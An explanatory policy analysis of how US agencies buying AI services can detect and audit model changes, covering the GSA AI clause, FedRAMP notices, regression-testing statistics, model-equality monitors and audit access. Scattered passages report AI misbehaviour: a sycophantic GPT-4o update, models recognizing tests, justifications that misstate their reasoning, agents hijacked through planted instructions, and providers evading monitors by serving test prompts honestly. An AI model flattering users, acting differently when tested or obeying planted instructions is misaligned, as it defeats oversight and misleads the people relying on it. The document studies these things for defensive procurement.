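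OpenAI said on May 2 that the update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

This change would very probably have triggered the clause, because a model that endorses whatever the user believes is less truthful. But the notice would have come too late to matter. If OpenAI identified the problem on April 27, it would have had until May 4 to report it, and by then it had withdrawn the update and explained it publicly. A lawyer for the government might argue that the testers had identified the problem before launch. OpenAI could answer that the testers only felt uneasy about a model with favorable test results,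 and so had not identified a material change.

xAI's chatbot Grok went through several changes in 2025 that had nothing to do with its weights. In February, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On May 14, an unauthorized edit to the instructions of the Grok account on the social network X led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI then began publishing its system instructions and promised stricter review of edits.

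In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to a code change that put outdated instructions in the bot's prompt for 16 hours. Within a week, the Defense Department announced its award to xAI.

All three changes to Grok would have triggered the clause, because each made the model more biased, less constrained or less truthful. The company had not authorized the May edit, so it could not have given advance notice. Publishing the instructions helps because outsiders can compare versions without waiting for the company to decide whether a change is material. This works only if the published text includes all the instructions the model receives.

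Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This probably would not have triggered the seven-day rule, because the routing was part of the product at launch. An agency moving to Fable 5 from an older model would have to find the effect in its own evaluation. If Anthropic later redirected more kinds of requests, the added caution would not count as a loss of guardrails, but the weaker answers might count as a loss of performance. An agency whose cases resembled the redirected requests could be badly affected even if the average customer noticed no change.

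On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. The revision does not by itself trigger the clause, because it changes a document, not the service an agency has bought. It is still a useful early signal, because if OpenAI trains later models to rely more on judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, an agency with vague instructions may see different results.

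### How FedRAMP treats changes

An agency's security staff already receive notices about changes to cloud services. FedRAMP long required a provider to request approval before making a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. The provider analyzed the security impact, an independent assessor usually tested the change, and the agency official responsible for the authorization had to agree. Providers complained that this delayed improvements for government customers, including security improvements.

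In 2025, as part of an overhaul called 20x, FedRAMP began replacing approval of significant changes with notification. In early 2026 it opened the new process to providers authorized under the older rules, who can now make most significant changes without asking first. How much notice they give depends on the class of the change.

| Class | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches and small feature updates | None |
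| Adaptive | A new model in an AI service that already has approval, if no agency data goes to a new service | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes |
| Transformative | An AI feature that uses agency data in a new way or sends it to a new company | 30 business days before the provider starts, again 10 business days before, and after it finishes |
| Change of impact category | A move from the moderate to the high security level | The provider needs a new assessment |

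In an emergency, FedRAMP lets a provider make a change first and supply the paperwork afterwards. For transformative changes, the provider must let agencies opt out where feasible, a stronger right than any the GSA clause attaches to its seven-day notice. FedRAMP's deadlines also run from the start or end of the change, whether or not anyone has noticed harm.

FedRAMP classifies changes by security risk, such as who can reach the data and which companies handle it, so it can miss the importance of a change in a model's behavior. A new model may wrongly flag twice as many disability claims for fraud without affecting either of these. The provider would class the change as adaptive and could report it two weeks after finishing it. A small adjustment to a filter or a standing instruction could count as routine and require no notice.

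The notice may also reach the wrong people. A security officer has little reason to worry when the provider adds a model to an approved service, but the manager of the claims office would want to retest at once. An agency could easily forward these notices to the staff who run its regression suite, the fixed set of test cases it runs on each version, though this would not reveal the changes that FedRAMP's rules leave out.

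### The vendors' case against broad duties

Companies object most to advance notice. BSA told GSA that its members update cloud and AI services continuously, and that having to give individual contracting officers 30 days' written notice would in effect force these companies to build a separate product for the government. It also warned that a 30-day wait could leave agencies exposed to a vulnerability the vendor already knew how to fix.

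Smaller contractors often build on a large vendor's platform and learn of its updates when everyone else does. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, an analysis of the March draft, warned that small businesses using frequently updated platforms might struggle to keep up with the notices.

Emergencies are a persuasive argument against a rigid advance-notice requirement, for safety fixes as well as security patches. If a vendor discovers that a simple trick makes its model explain how to build a weapon, it should not leave the gap open for a month while a notice period runs. The seven-day rule avoids this problem because it lets the vendor act first. BSA itself proposed prompt notice after the fact for urgent security patches. The agency still needs that notice because a hurried fix may also block legitimate work.

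The vendors' claim that advance notice requires a separate government product is weaker for changes to weights than for changes to filters and routing. Microsoft already keeps weights fixed in Azure Government and announces new default versions in advance. Vendors adjust filters and routing often and for many customers at once, and freezing these layers for the government would cost money and could leave agencies with older protections.

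Broad notice duties can also cause alert fatigue, where people ignore warnings because they get too many. An official who receives 40 notices a month about harmless adjustments may miss an important one. To avoid this, BSA proposed letting release notes and similar public channels satisfy the duty. These can work well, as OpenAI's changelog entry on its image-encoding bug did.

Release notes are less reliable when the vendor underestimates a change. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its notes on the GPT-4o updates had not contained enough information. An agency also may not be able to learn from a general release note whether the change has reached its government region, and if its contractor uses several vendors, it would have to watch several pages. A contract could reasonably leave ordinary updates to public notes and require direct notice of any change that crosses a threshold it sets.

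The vendor would then need to know when a change crosses the agency's threshold, which it can only estimate from its own tests unless the agency shares its test cases. But a vendor that has the cases could tune the model to pass them, deliberately or not, and the test results would become a poorer guide to how the model handles real claims. An agency could share one set of cases for the vendor's checks and keep another secret for its own.

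## Testing for changes the vendor did not announce

An agency can start a regression suite with the test cases it keeps secret from the vendor. If it runs them on a schedule, it can also catch unannounced changes. The agency usually has only query access, so it can send text to the model and read the reply, but it cannot inspect the weights, filters or routing.

Sometimes a vendor doesn't announce a change because it doesn't know about it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

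A regression suite measures how a change affects the agency's own work. Statistical comparisons of a model's outputs can catch smaller changes, but they show little about whether a change matters.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. Performance appeared to fall on two, recognizing prime numbers and writing code. News outlets asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining.

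Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the study's arithmetic test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was checking, so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the default guess. In the coding test, the June version added text around its programs. The study counted this as a failure because the output would not run as it stood, without checking whether the code itself was correct. A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites.

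The criticism is right about ability, but an agency's software often depends on behavior. If the benefits agency's system expects only the name of a queue and the model starts adding a polite explanation, the system may reject every claim. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned that such drift breaks products built on these models. A suite should score format and correctness separately because the remedies differ. The contractor may be able to fix a format problem by editing the instructions, but if the model has become worse at reading handwriting, the agency may need another one.

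The suite also needs cases from every queue, because if all the test claims belonged in the "pay" queue, a model that put every claim there would score 100 percent.

### How many cases a suite needs

The benefits agency can draw its test cases from past claims. It should keep its own instructions and settings fixed, and it should save every answer because the old version of the model may no longer be available after an unannounced change.

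Suppose the model sorts 95 percent of claims correctly and the agency wants to notice a fall to 92 percent, which would misroute another 600 people's claims each week. By convention, it might accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting shifts in either direction, and want an 80 percent chance of catching the fall. Statisticians call this second figure the test's power. If the agency tests the old version on one random sample of claims and the new version on another, it can use the formula for comparing two proportions in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes:

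$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases in each sample, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates (0.95 and 0.92), and *p̄* is their average. The *z* values, 1.960 and 0.842, correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The formula gives about 1,060 cases per sample, or 2,120 in all.

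Running both versions on the same cases takes far fewer. Suppose 5 percent of the cases turn from right to wrong and 2 percent turn from wrong to right, which is the same net fall of three points. Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided*, a page of statistical code, implements a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d-\delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

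In this formula *d* is the share of cases that changed in either direction (0.07) and *δ* is the net fall (0.03). The agency needs about 610 cases.

Pairing helps because some claims are hard for any version. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the illegible forms, and the agency needs extra cases to average out the imbalance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two versions' scores. In this example, the variance per case falls from 0.121 to 0.069. If the two versions made their mistakes independently of each other, about 12 percent of cases would change and pairing would not reduce the variance.

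With 610 cases, the agency should expect about 30 to change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 42 cases and calculates how likely such a lopsided split would be by chance. Caseworkers therefore need to determine the correct queue only for claims that the two versions sorted differently. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the test's exact conditional variant has considerably less power than the simple asymptotic one.

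A test suite that is large enough overall may still contain too few cases from one group. If a fifth of claims are handwritten, a random suite of 610 claims will contain about 122 handwritten ones. Detecting a fall in accuracy on handwritten claims from 90 to 84 percent would take about 260 of them, if 9 percent change from right to wrong and 3 percent from wrong to right. The agency should therefore add extra handwritten claims to the suite.

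### Random answers and false alarms

Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the 2023 ChatGPT study found the same version's answers differed between runs at rates of 2.8 and 7 percent. A contract that treated a change as material whenever more than 1 percent of test claims moved to a different queue could therefore flag an unchanged model. The agency can avoid this by comparing two runs of the approved version, which Kaplan calls a null test, and setting the threshold above the share of claims that move between them.

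Asking the model each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise. In one of Miller's illustrative calculations, a test with 198 questions could detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Each additional answer helps less, because more answers cannot make up for having too few questions. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behavior under test and can increase the variance between questions.

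Related cases add less information than the same number of independent cases. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a reading passage, the margin of error on one benchmark tripled. If 50 of the benefits agency's cases came from one clinic's form, the agency should treat them as a group in its analysis.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will average two or three a year. The agency could repeat the test before acting on an alarm, or use a method that combines evidence from successive tests.

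A finding of "no change detected" should include how large a change the test could have missed. One of Kaplan's tests checked whether a model still refused 35 harmful requests. It could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 percentage points, so finding no change with a suite that small is weak evidence that the model stayed the same.

### Comparing output distributions

The other approach ignores whether answers are right and compares the whole pattern of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used version, which works as follows:

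1. Choose a set of prompts. In their main experiments, they asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about 10 replies per prompt from a trusted reference and 10 from the service under test, or 250 from each.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the kernel, a measure of similarity.
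4. Average the similarity within the reference sample, within the test sample, and between the two. The distance is the sum of the two "within" averages minus twice the "between" average.
5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times.
6. Conclude that the services differ if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one.

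For example, suppose replies from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and replies from different sources match at 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save computing costs). It detected additional training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training used computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. It detected every replacement of one model by another, except between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the swaps.

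They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as if the provider had substituted a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. Gao and colleagues did not share the results with any provider before publication.)

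For a closed model like Claude or GPT-6, an agency has no published weights to use as a reference. It can instead compare new replies with those it saved when it approved the model. This would reveal a change since approval, but it could not show that the vendor was supplying the right model at that time.

A detected difference may also be harmless. Across providers, the kernel distance explained about 39 percent of the variation in how far their accuracy differed on a coding task. An agency that finds a difference should therefore run its regression suite before suspending anything.

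### Cheaper monitors and deliberate evasion

Newer methods can use very short replies, which makes frequent checks affordable. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that accumulates evidence over repeated checks. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for customers who buy through resellers.

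| Method | Requests per check | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Whole replies, position by position |
| Leshin and colleagues | 800 | Very short replies, converted into lists of numbers |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Choices from a fixed list, such as a letter or a color |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | The first word of replies to prompts on which two words are nearly tied |

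Chauvin and colleagues test for changes using the few prompts on which a model's first word can vary even at temperature zero, when it is normally the same every time. On these prompts, two words are almost equally likely, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. They estimated that hourly checks would cost about $2 a year, compared with $67 for a slightly less accurate version of the kernel test. Over 23 days they monitored 53 live services and found lasting changes in eight. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The method could not be used on about a fifth of the services they searched, because they found no suitable prompts.

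Very sensitive monitors also react to changes that may not matter. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged one provider, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. The monitor flagged another provider at nearly every check. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings or instructions could trigger their test even when the model was the same. An agency that buys through an integrator may still want to know when instructions have been edited.

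A supplier can hide a substitution in several ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the kernel test did no better than chance when a provider sent only a fifth of requests to a quantized model. Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected a smaller share of requests, so the test might have missed them too, depending on how badly they distorted the replies. A dishonest provider could also recognize test prompts it has seen before and send only those to the genuine model.

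Cai and colleagues also checked for exact matches. Across 100 questions, the replies from commercial services never fully matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models, even with randomness switched off. An agency therefore can't treat a single altered reply as proof of a change. Comparing log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, is a more sensitive test, but many vendors withhold them and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model.

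The strongest check they considered uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their trial, using one reduced total output under heavy load by less than 3 percent. The vendor or cloud provider has to supply the environment, so an agency would need to negotiate for it.

### When tests differ from the real work

An agency can run a sound test on a different system from the one its staff use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT in long conversations about conspiracies and delusions. It compared the public website with the programming interface that OpenAI offered for evaluating the same models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface as on the website. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed,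 with more harmful behavior on the website.

They also compared their October 2025 results for a GPT-5 alias with results from that August. In August, harmful behavior had been about ten times as common as helpful behavior, and by October the balance had reversed. The study was small and its human graders agreed only moderately, but these gaps are large. If an agency's staff use a chat product, tests through the programming interface may be a poor guide to the responses they get. The benefits agency should send its test claims through the contractor's own software, using the same account and cloud region as real claims.

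Changing a model's settings can also change its behavior. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek extra resources or influence. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning turned off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If a contractor turns reasoning off to save money, the agency's earlier test results may no longer apply.

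Models can also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal states of six models and found that all of them distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The effect on their answers is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment where artificially altering a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-related behavior, in different directions for different models. Kaplan cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. In his own experiments, the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others.

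The risk that the model will recognize a test is probably low for sorting claims, because the test cases are real claims. It is higher when an agency checks safety behavior, such as whether the model obeys a hidden instruction in a form to approve the claim. The agency can mix its tests into the day's traffic and remove giveaways such as old dates. It must also label the tests in its own system so that no test result reaches a claimant.

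Test cases lose value over time. In a 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor listed contamination, where test questions enter a model's training data, among the hard problems of evaluation. Even a secret test suite passes through the vendor's computers at every run, so it stays secret only if the vendor keeps its promise not to train on government data. One warning sign is a score that rises on old cases but not on newly collected ones. Cases also become outdated when benefit rules or forms change. The agency can replace some cases each quarter, running the outgoing and incoming ones once on the same model version to keep scores comparable over time.

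### Rare but serious errors

Suppose a change makes the model ask terminally ill claimants for a missing document when they need urgent help. If this affects 1 claim in 1,000, it harms 20 people a week at the benefits agency. A random suite of 610 cases has a 54 percent chance of containing no such claim. Even a perfect score on all 610 would show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 200, with 95 percent confidence. The agency would need about 3,000 random cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this error at least once.

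The agency would do better to write a separate set of test cases for the mistakes it most fears, and to investigate any failure on them instead of averaging it into the overall score. These cases catch only the mistakes somebody anticipated, so the agency should also monitor its live results. With 20,000 claims a week, it has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 3.5 percent in the share sent to the fraud queue from one week to the next. Live monitoring covers the production system itself, and there is no test for the model to recognize.

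But the claims may have changed, perhaps because of a new form or an actual increase in fraud. If the fraud share rises while the answers on the regression suite stay the same, a change in the claims is the more likely cause. If both shift, the agency should suspect the system. It needs records from the vendor and the contractor to find out which part changed.

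## Audit access to models, logs and documents

A routing log can sometimes identify the cause at once. Suppose the share of claims going to the fraud queue has risen from 3 to 3.5 percent, and the contractor's log shows a new rule that sends a tenth of all claims to a cheaper model. If that model flags 8 percent of its claims and the original still flags 3 percent of the rest, the rule accounts for the whole rise, about 100 extra people a week. Test queries alone could have revealed the rise, but the agency needed the log to find the rule. The agency should then run the same claims through both models to check whether the rule selects claims that look more suspicious.

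A contract that promises an "audit" without saying what the auditor may see could leave the agency with nothing but test queries.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by how much of a system the auditor can see. Black-box access only lets the auditor query the system. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each possible word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as training data and internal test results.

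A government agency can usefully treat logs of its own cases separately from a vendor's internal files, because it can often get the logs even when it has no hope of getting the files.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send test claims and read the results | Does the system still sort handwritten claims correctly? | Why did it get worse? |
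| Logs and traces | Read what the system recorded about real claims | Which model sorted this claim, and under which routing rule? | Why did the model choose the fraud queue? |
| Internal documents and staff | Read test reports and incident records, and interview the people who wrote them | Did the vendor test scanned forms before release? | Are the records complete? |
| Weights and training records | Study the model's internal calculations, retrain a copy, search the training data | Did the agency's test claims end up in the training data? | Does the full system, with its filters and routing, behave the same way? |

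*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum an audit needs, because it produces evidence about the actual system and not just a description of it. The same test keeps working after a developer changes the model's design, as long as inputs and outputs keep their form. An auditor can also put the same case to a model thousands of times, which is impossible with a human hiring manager. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed" to match the system's behavior in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the system that people use, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved differently on ChatGPT's website than through the programming interface.

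Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but point out that they miss rare failures and don't show whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter around it. Access to the weights helps most in testing for deliberate attacks, such as an instruction to approve a claim hidden in a scanned form. A tester limited to queries has to guess which wording would work, whereas software with access to the weights can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output and search for a successful attack much more efficiently. An auditor with the weights can also train a copy of the model on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

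Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Comparing the model's answers can show only that the auditor has found no pandering so far. If a simple classifier couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal activity, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model does not treat them differently. But a classifier that could tell them apart wouldn't prove pandering, since a model may represent a user's politics without acting on them. These methods are also imperfect and still developing.

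For most civilian work, the types of access in the second and third rows of the table are probably more useful than the type in the fourth. The benefits agency has few people who could interpret a model's weights, and its most likely problems are a changed route, filter or instruction. Weight access makes more sense for a specialist body that can share its findings with many agencies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" based on depth of access. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months querying several versions of a system. They can switch its safety classifiers on and off, and they see a limited amount of private information. At the second, they also interview staff, read safety documents and samples of training and testing logs, and rerun some of the company's own evaluations. They can develop a statistical signature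 of the model to confirm that customers are getting the version they audited. The top two levels involve continuing oversight and aim to catch deliberate deception, but auditors cannot yet carry them out.

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want governments to require frontier audits in procurement, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defense.

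Even a thorough audit can mislead a buyer. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which the weights stay the same but a change to a filter, tool or routing rule makes the audit's conclusions obsolete, sometimes within days. A company may also run many versions at once, including some for particular customers, so an audit of the commercial version of Claude might provide little information about Claude Gov. An agency relying on someone else's audit should ask which version, instructions and filters the auditors examined, and which changes would invalidate the result.

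The right settings for a test depend on its purpose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that when evaluators get no access before release, the public product's guardrails can hide what a model can do, and rate limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities therefore wants the guardrails off, but the benefits agency wants to test with them on because its staff and claimants will encounter the resulting refusals.

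### Testing the deployed system under the GSA clause

The final GSA clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. According to Zava, the agency can run its own benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. This matters to the benefits agency because its contractor might otherwise demonstrate a copy of the model without the production filters or routing.

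The contractor must make "best efforts" to provide tools and interfaces for these tests. In GSA's March draft, the contractor "must provide" them. The softer wording allows for integrators that may not control the vendor's systems, but a contractor could try hard, fail to deliver a usable testing route and still comply. Zava suggests trying out the route during the pilot, when the agency can still choose another supplier. The order could also settle how many test claims the agency may send each day, who pays for them and whether they count against its rate limit.

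The March draft counted the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data and did not require the government to disclose them. Because the draft also banned training on government data, a vendor could not lawfully have used test claims to improve its model. The June draft kept the secrecy with an exception. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) explains that the government would have had to disclose data or methods that it used as grounds for terminating a contract over the "unbiased AI principles".

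Neither Zava nor Will mentions the secrecy rule when describing the final testing right. An agency can remove any doubt by stating in its order that its test cases are government data and that the supplier may not keep or train on them.

### Traces, and what they leave out

A trace records the steps between a request and an answer. For one disability claim, it might show that the system read a four-page scan, looked up the rule on medical evidence, passed the claim to a particular model and sent it to the fraud queue. With enough traces, the agency can find every claim that went through a faulty route.

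Under the final clause, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, routing decisions, the sources the system retrieved and any access by human reviewers. Zava reports that the summary must be available through a documented programming interface, along with an administrative audit trail. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor can use its best efforts to develop it and offer an interim substitute.

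The March draft went further, requiring a reason for each routing decision, links to the sources used and relevant excerpts from them. Industry's main complaint was that contractors often don't control the models. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from CGP, a trade group for government contractors, argues that most contractors integrate or use models that other companies own, and so cannot compel those companies to disclose intermediate steps, as the June draft would have required.

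That is a fair objection to a guarantee about the vendor's internal processing, but integrators can still record what their own software does. The benefits agency's contractor knows when it received a claim, which instructions and model name it sent, what came back and whether a person changed the result. The agency should list these fields in its order and require the contractor to keep the logs at least until the claimants' time to appeal has run out. The March draft required contractors to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which would not cover a badly sorted claim.

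The clause also includes a warning that a trace summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". According to Casper and colleagues, the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to reflect how they reached them. A summary might attribute a fraud flag to a mismatched signature when the real cause was a faint scan. The agency could test this by submitting the same claims with cleaner scans. It would need to repeat the comparison across many claims, because explanation methods that rely on changed inputs can also lead it to mistake a correlation for a cause. In the meantime, caseworkers shouldn't copy the summary into a denial letter as the reason for the decision.

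Alston & Bird (2026) reports that commenters at GSA's listening session in July said summaries might create a false sense of security and that they would prefer unsummarized reasoning traces. Raw traces would reveal steps that a summary omits, but even a model's full written reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

### Documents on request

Will reports that contractors must supply documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, including their own testing methods. If compliance depends on how the model is configured and deployed, the contractor must also provide guidance, documentation and technical capability, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This could help an agency whose staff can turn logging on or off.

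The March draft gives a better idea of what an agency might usefully request. It listed system cards (a vendor's published account of a model's abilities and risks), known biases and limitations, performance measurements, and whatever the agency needed for the impact assessment that OMB requires for high-impact AI. Even that draft asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested its model on scanned forms would not have had to run that test. Crowell & Moring noted that GSA added an exception for trade secrets in the June draft.

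If the contractor alone decides what is secret, it can use an exception like this to avoid the duty entirely. An agency could ask for a redacted version that at least includes the kinds of cases tested and the model's scores, or ask that a few officials be allowed to read the original under a confidentiality agreement.

The March list covered documents but not interviews. Some OpenAI testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An auditor who saw only its good test scores would have missed this, but might have learned of it in an interview. Brundage and colleagues value interviews because knowing who wrote a document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

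### What the older audit powers reach

The government could inspect its contractors' records long before it bought AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. For most negotiated contracts above a set value, federal law lets GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions relating to it, until three years after final payment. GAO can check whether a contractor billed the benefits agency for the right number of tokens. It could also ask for claim logs that relate to the contract, if they still exist.

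The law does not require a contractor to create or keep records that it would not keep in the ordinary course of business. If the contractor deletes its logs after 30 days, they may be gone before GAO asks for them. GAO's power also generally does not cover subcontractors that supply commercial products, and AI vendors that sell through an integrator often fall under this exception.

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate their own agencies, have full access to those agencies' records and can subpoena documents and electronic data from companies. An inspector general investigating wrongly denied claims could obtain a vendor's internal emails about a faulty update. But most inspectors general cannot compel a contractor's employees to testify. Subpoenas are for information that already exists, so they are a poor way to find out what the model would do with 600 new test claims.

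Contract auditors have even less reason to look inside a commercial product. When the government pays for custom work at cost, auditors examine labor, materials and overhead because those determine the price. For commercial products, the government usually relies on market prices and exempts the seller from certifying its costs. This saves companies a lot of accounting and brings more of them into the federal market. But the benefits agency needs to know whether the system sorted correctly, and a traditional audit of payments would not show that.

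FedRAMP's independent assessors examine the technology more directly. A cloud provider normally hires an accredited assessor, who checks its security controls, scans for vulnerabilities and tries to break into its systems. The assessor can establish whether the provider encrypts claimants' records, limits who can read them and protects its logs from tampering. Agencies use the assessor's report when deciding whether to authorize the service.

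Like FedRAMP's rules on reporting changes, these checks cover security, so a service could pass all of them and still sort claims badly. An agency could also ask the same assessor to test the service's behavior, but that would be a separate job requiring different expertise. A provider that pays its own assessor also has some influence over the relationship. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that the industry explore payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

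### Government testing institutes

Two government bodies have the expertise that most agencies lack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the AI Security Institute is part of Britain's technology ministry. Both focus on serious risks to security and public safety, such as AI models helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

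The American and British testing institutes depend largely on voluntary agreements for access to closed models. The predecessor of CAISI, the American institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for access to major models before and after release. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The British institute also tests models by arrangement with their developers. Neither institute needs permission to test open-weight models. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of several such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks than agents built on leading American models.

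Developers can voluntarily give government testers deeper access than customers get. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given British testers prototype safeguards and versions of its models without the usual refusals. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent and could take control in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

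The British institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took far more expert effort on some newer models. In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. The draft guidance on automated benchmark tests that CAISI's parent agency published in January 2026 may be more directly useful to an agency setting up its own test suite.

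The benefits agency would learn little about handwritten claims from these tests. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An agency can at least ask a vendor whether either institute tested the version on offer, with what access, and whether officials may read the full findings in confidence.

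Regulators have a stronger legal position in the European Union. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, and it can request access to a model through programming interfaces or source code. Public buyers do not have these powers, so a buyer that wants to test its own system still needs a contract term.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and small vendors

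Vendors have good reason to worry about deep access, because a copied model could destroy much of a company's commercial advantage and, if the model is dangerous, put the public at risk. Casper and colleagues propose several ways to let auditors study the weights without taking a copy. An auditor could send analysis programs to the company's servers and receive only the results, or develop a test on a mock model and have the company run it on the real one. For more sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room at the company's offices. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) similarly discusses sandboxes and encrypted interfaces.

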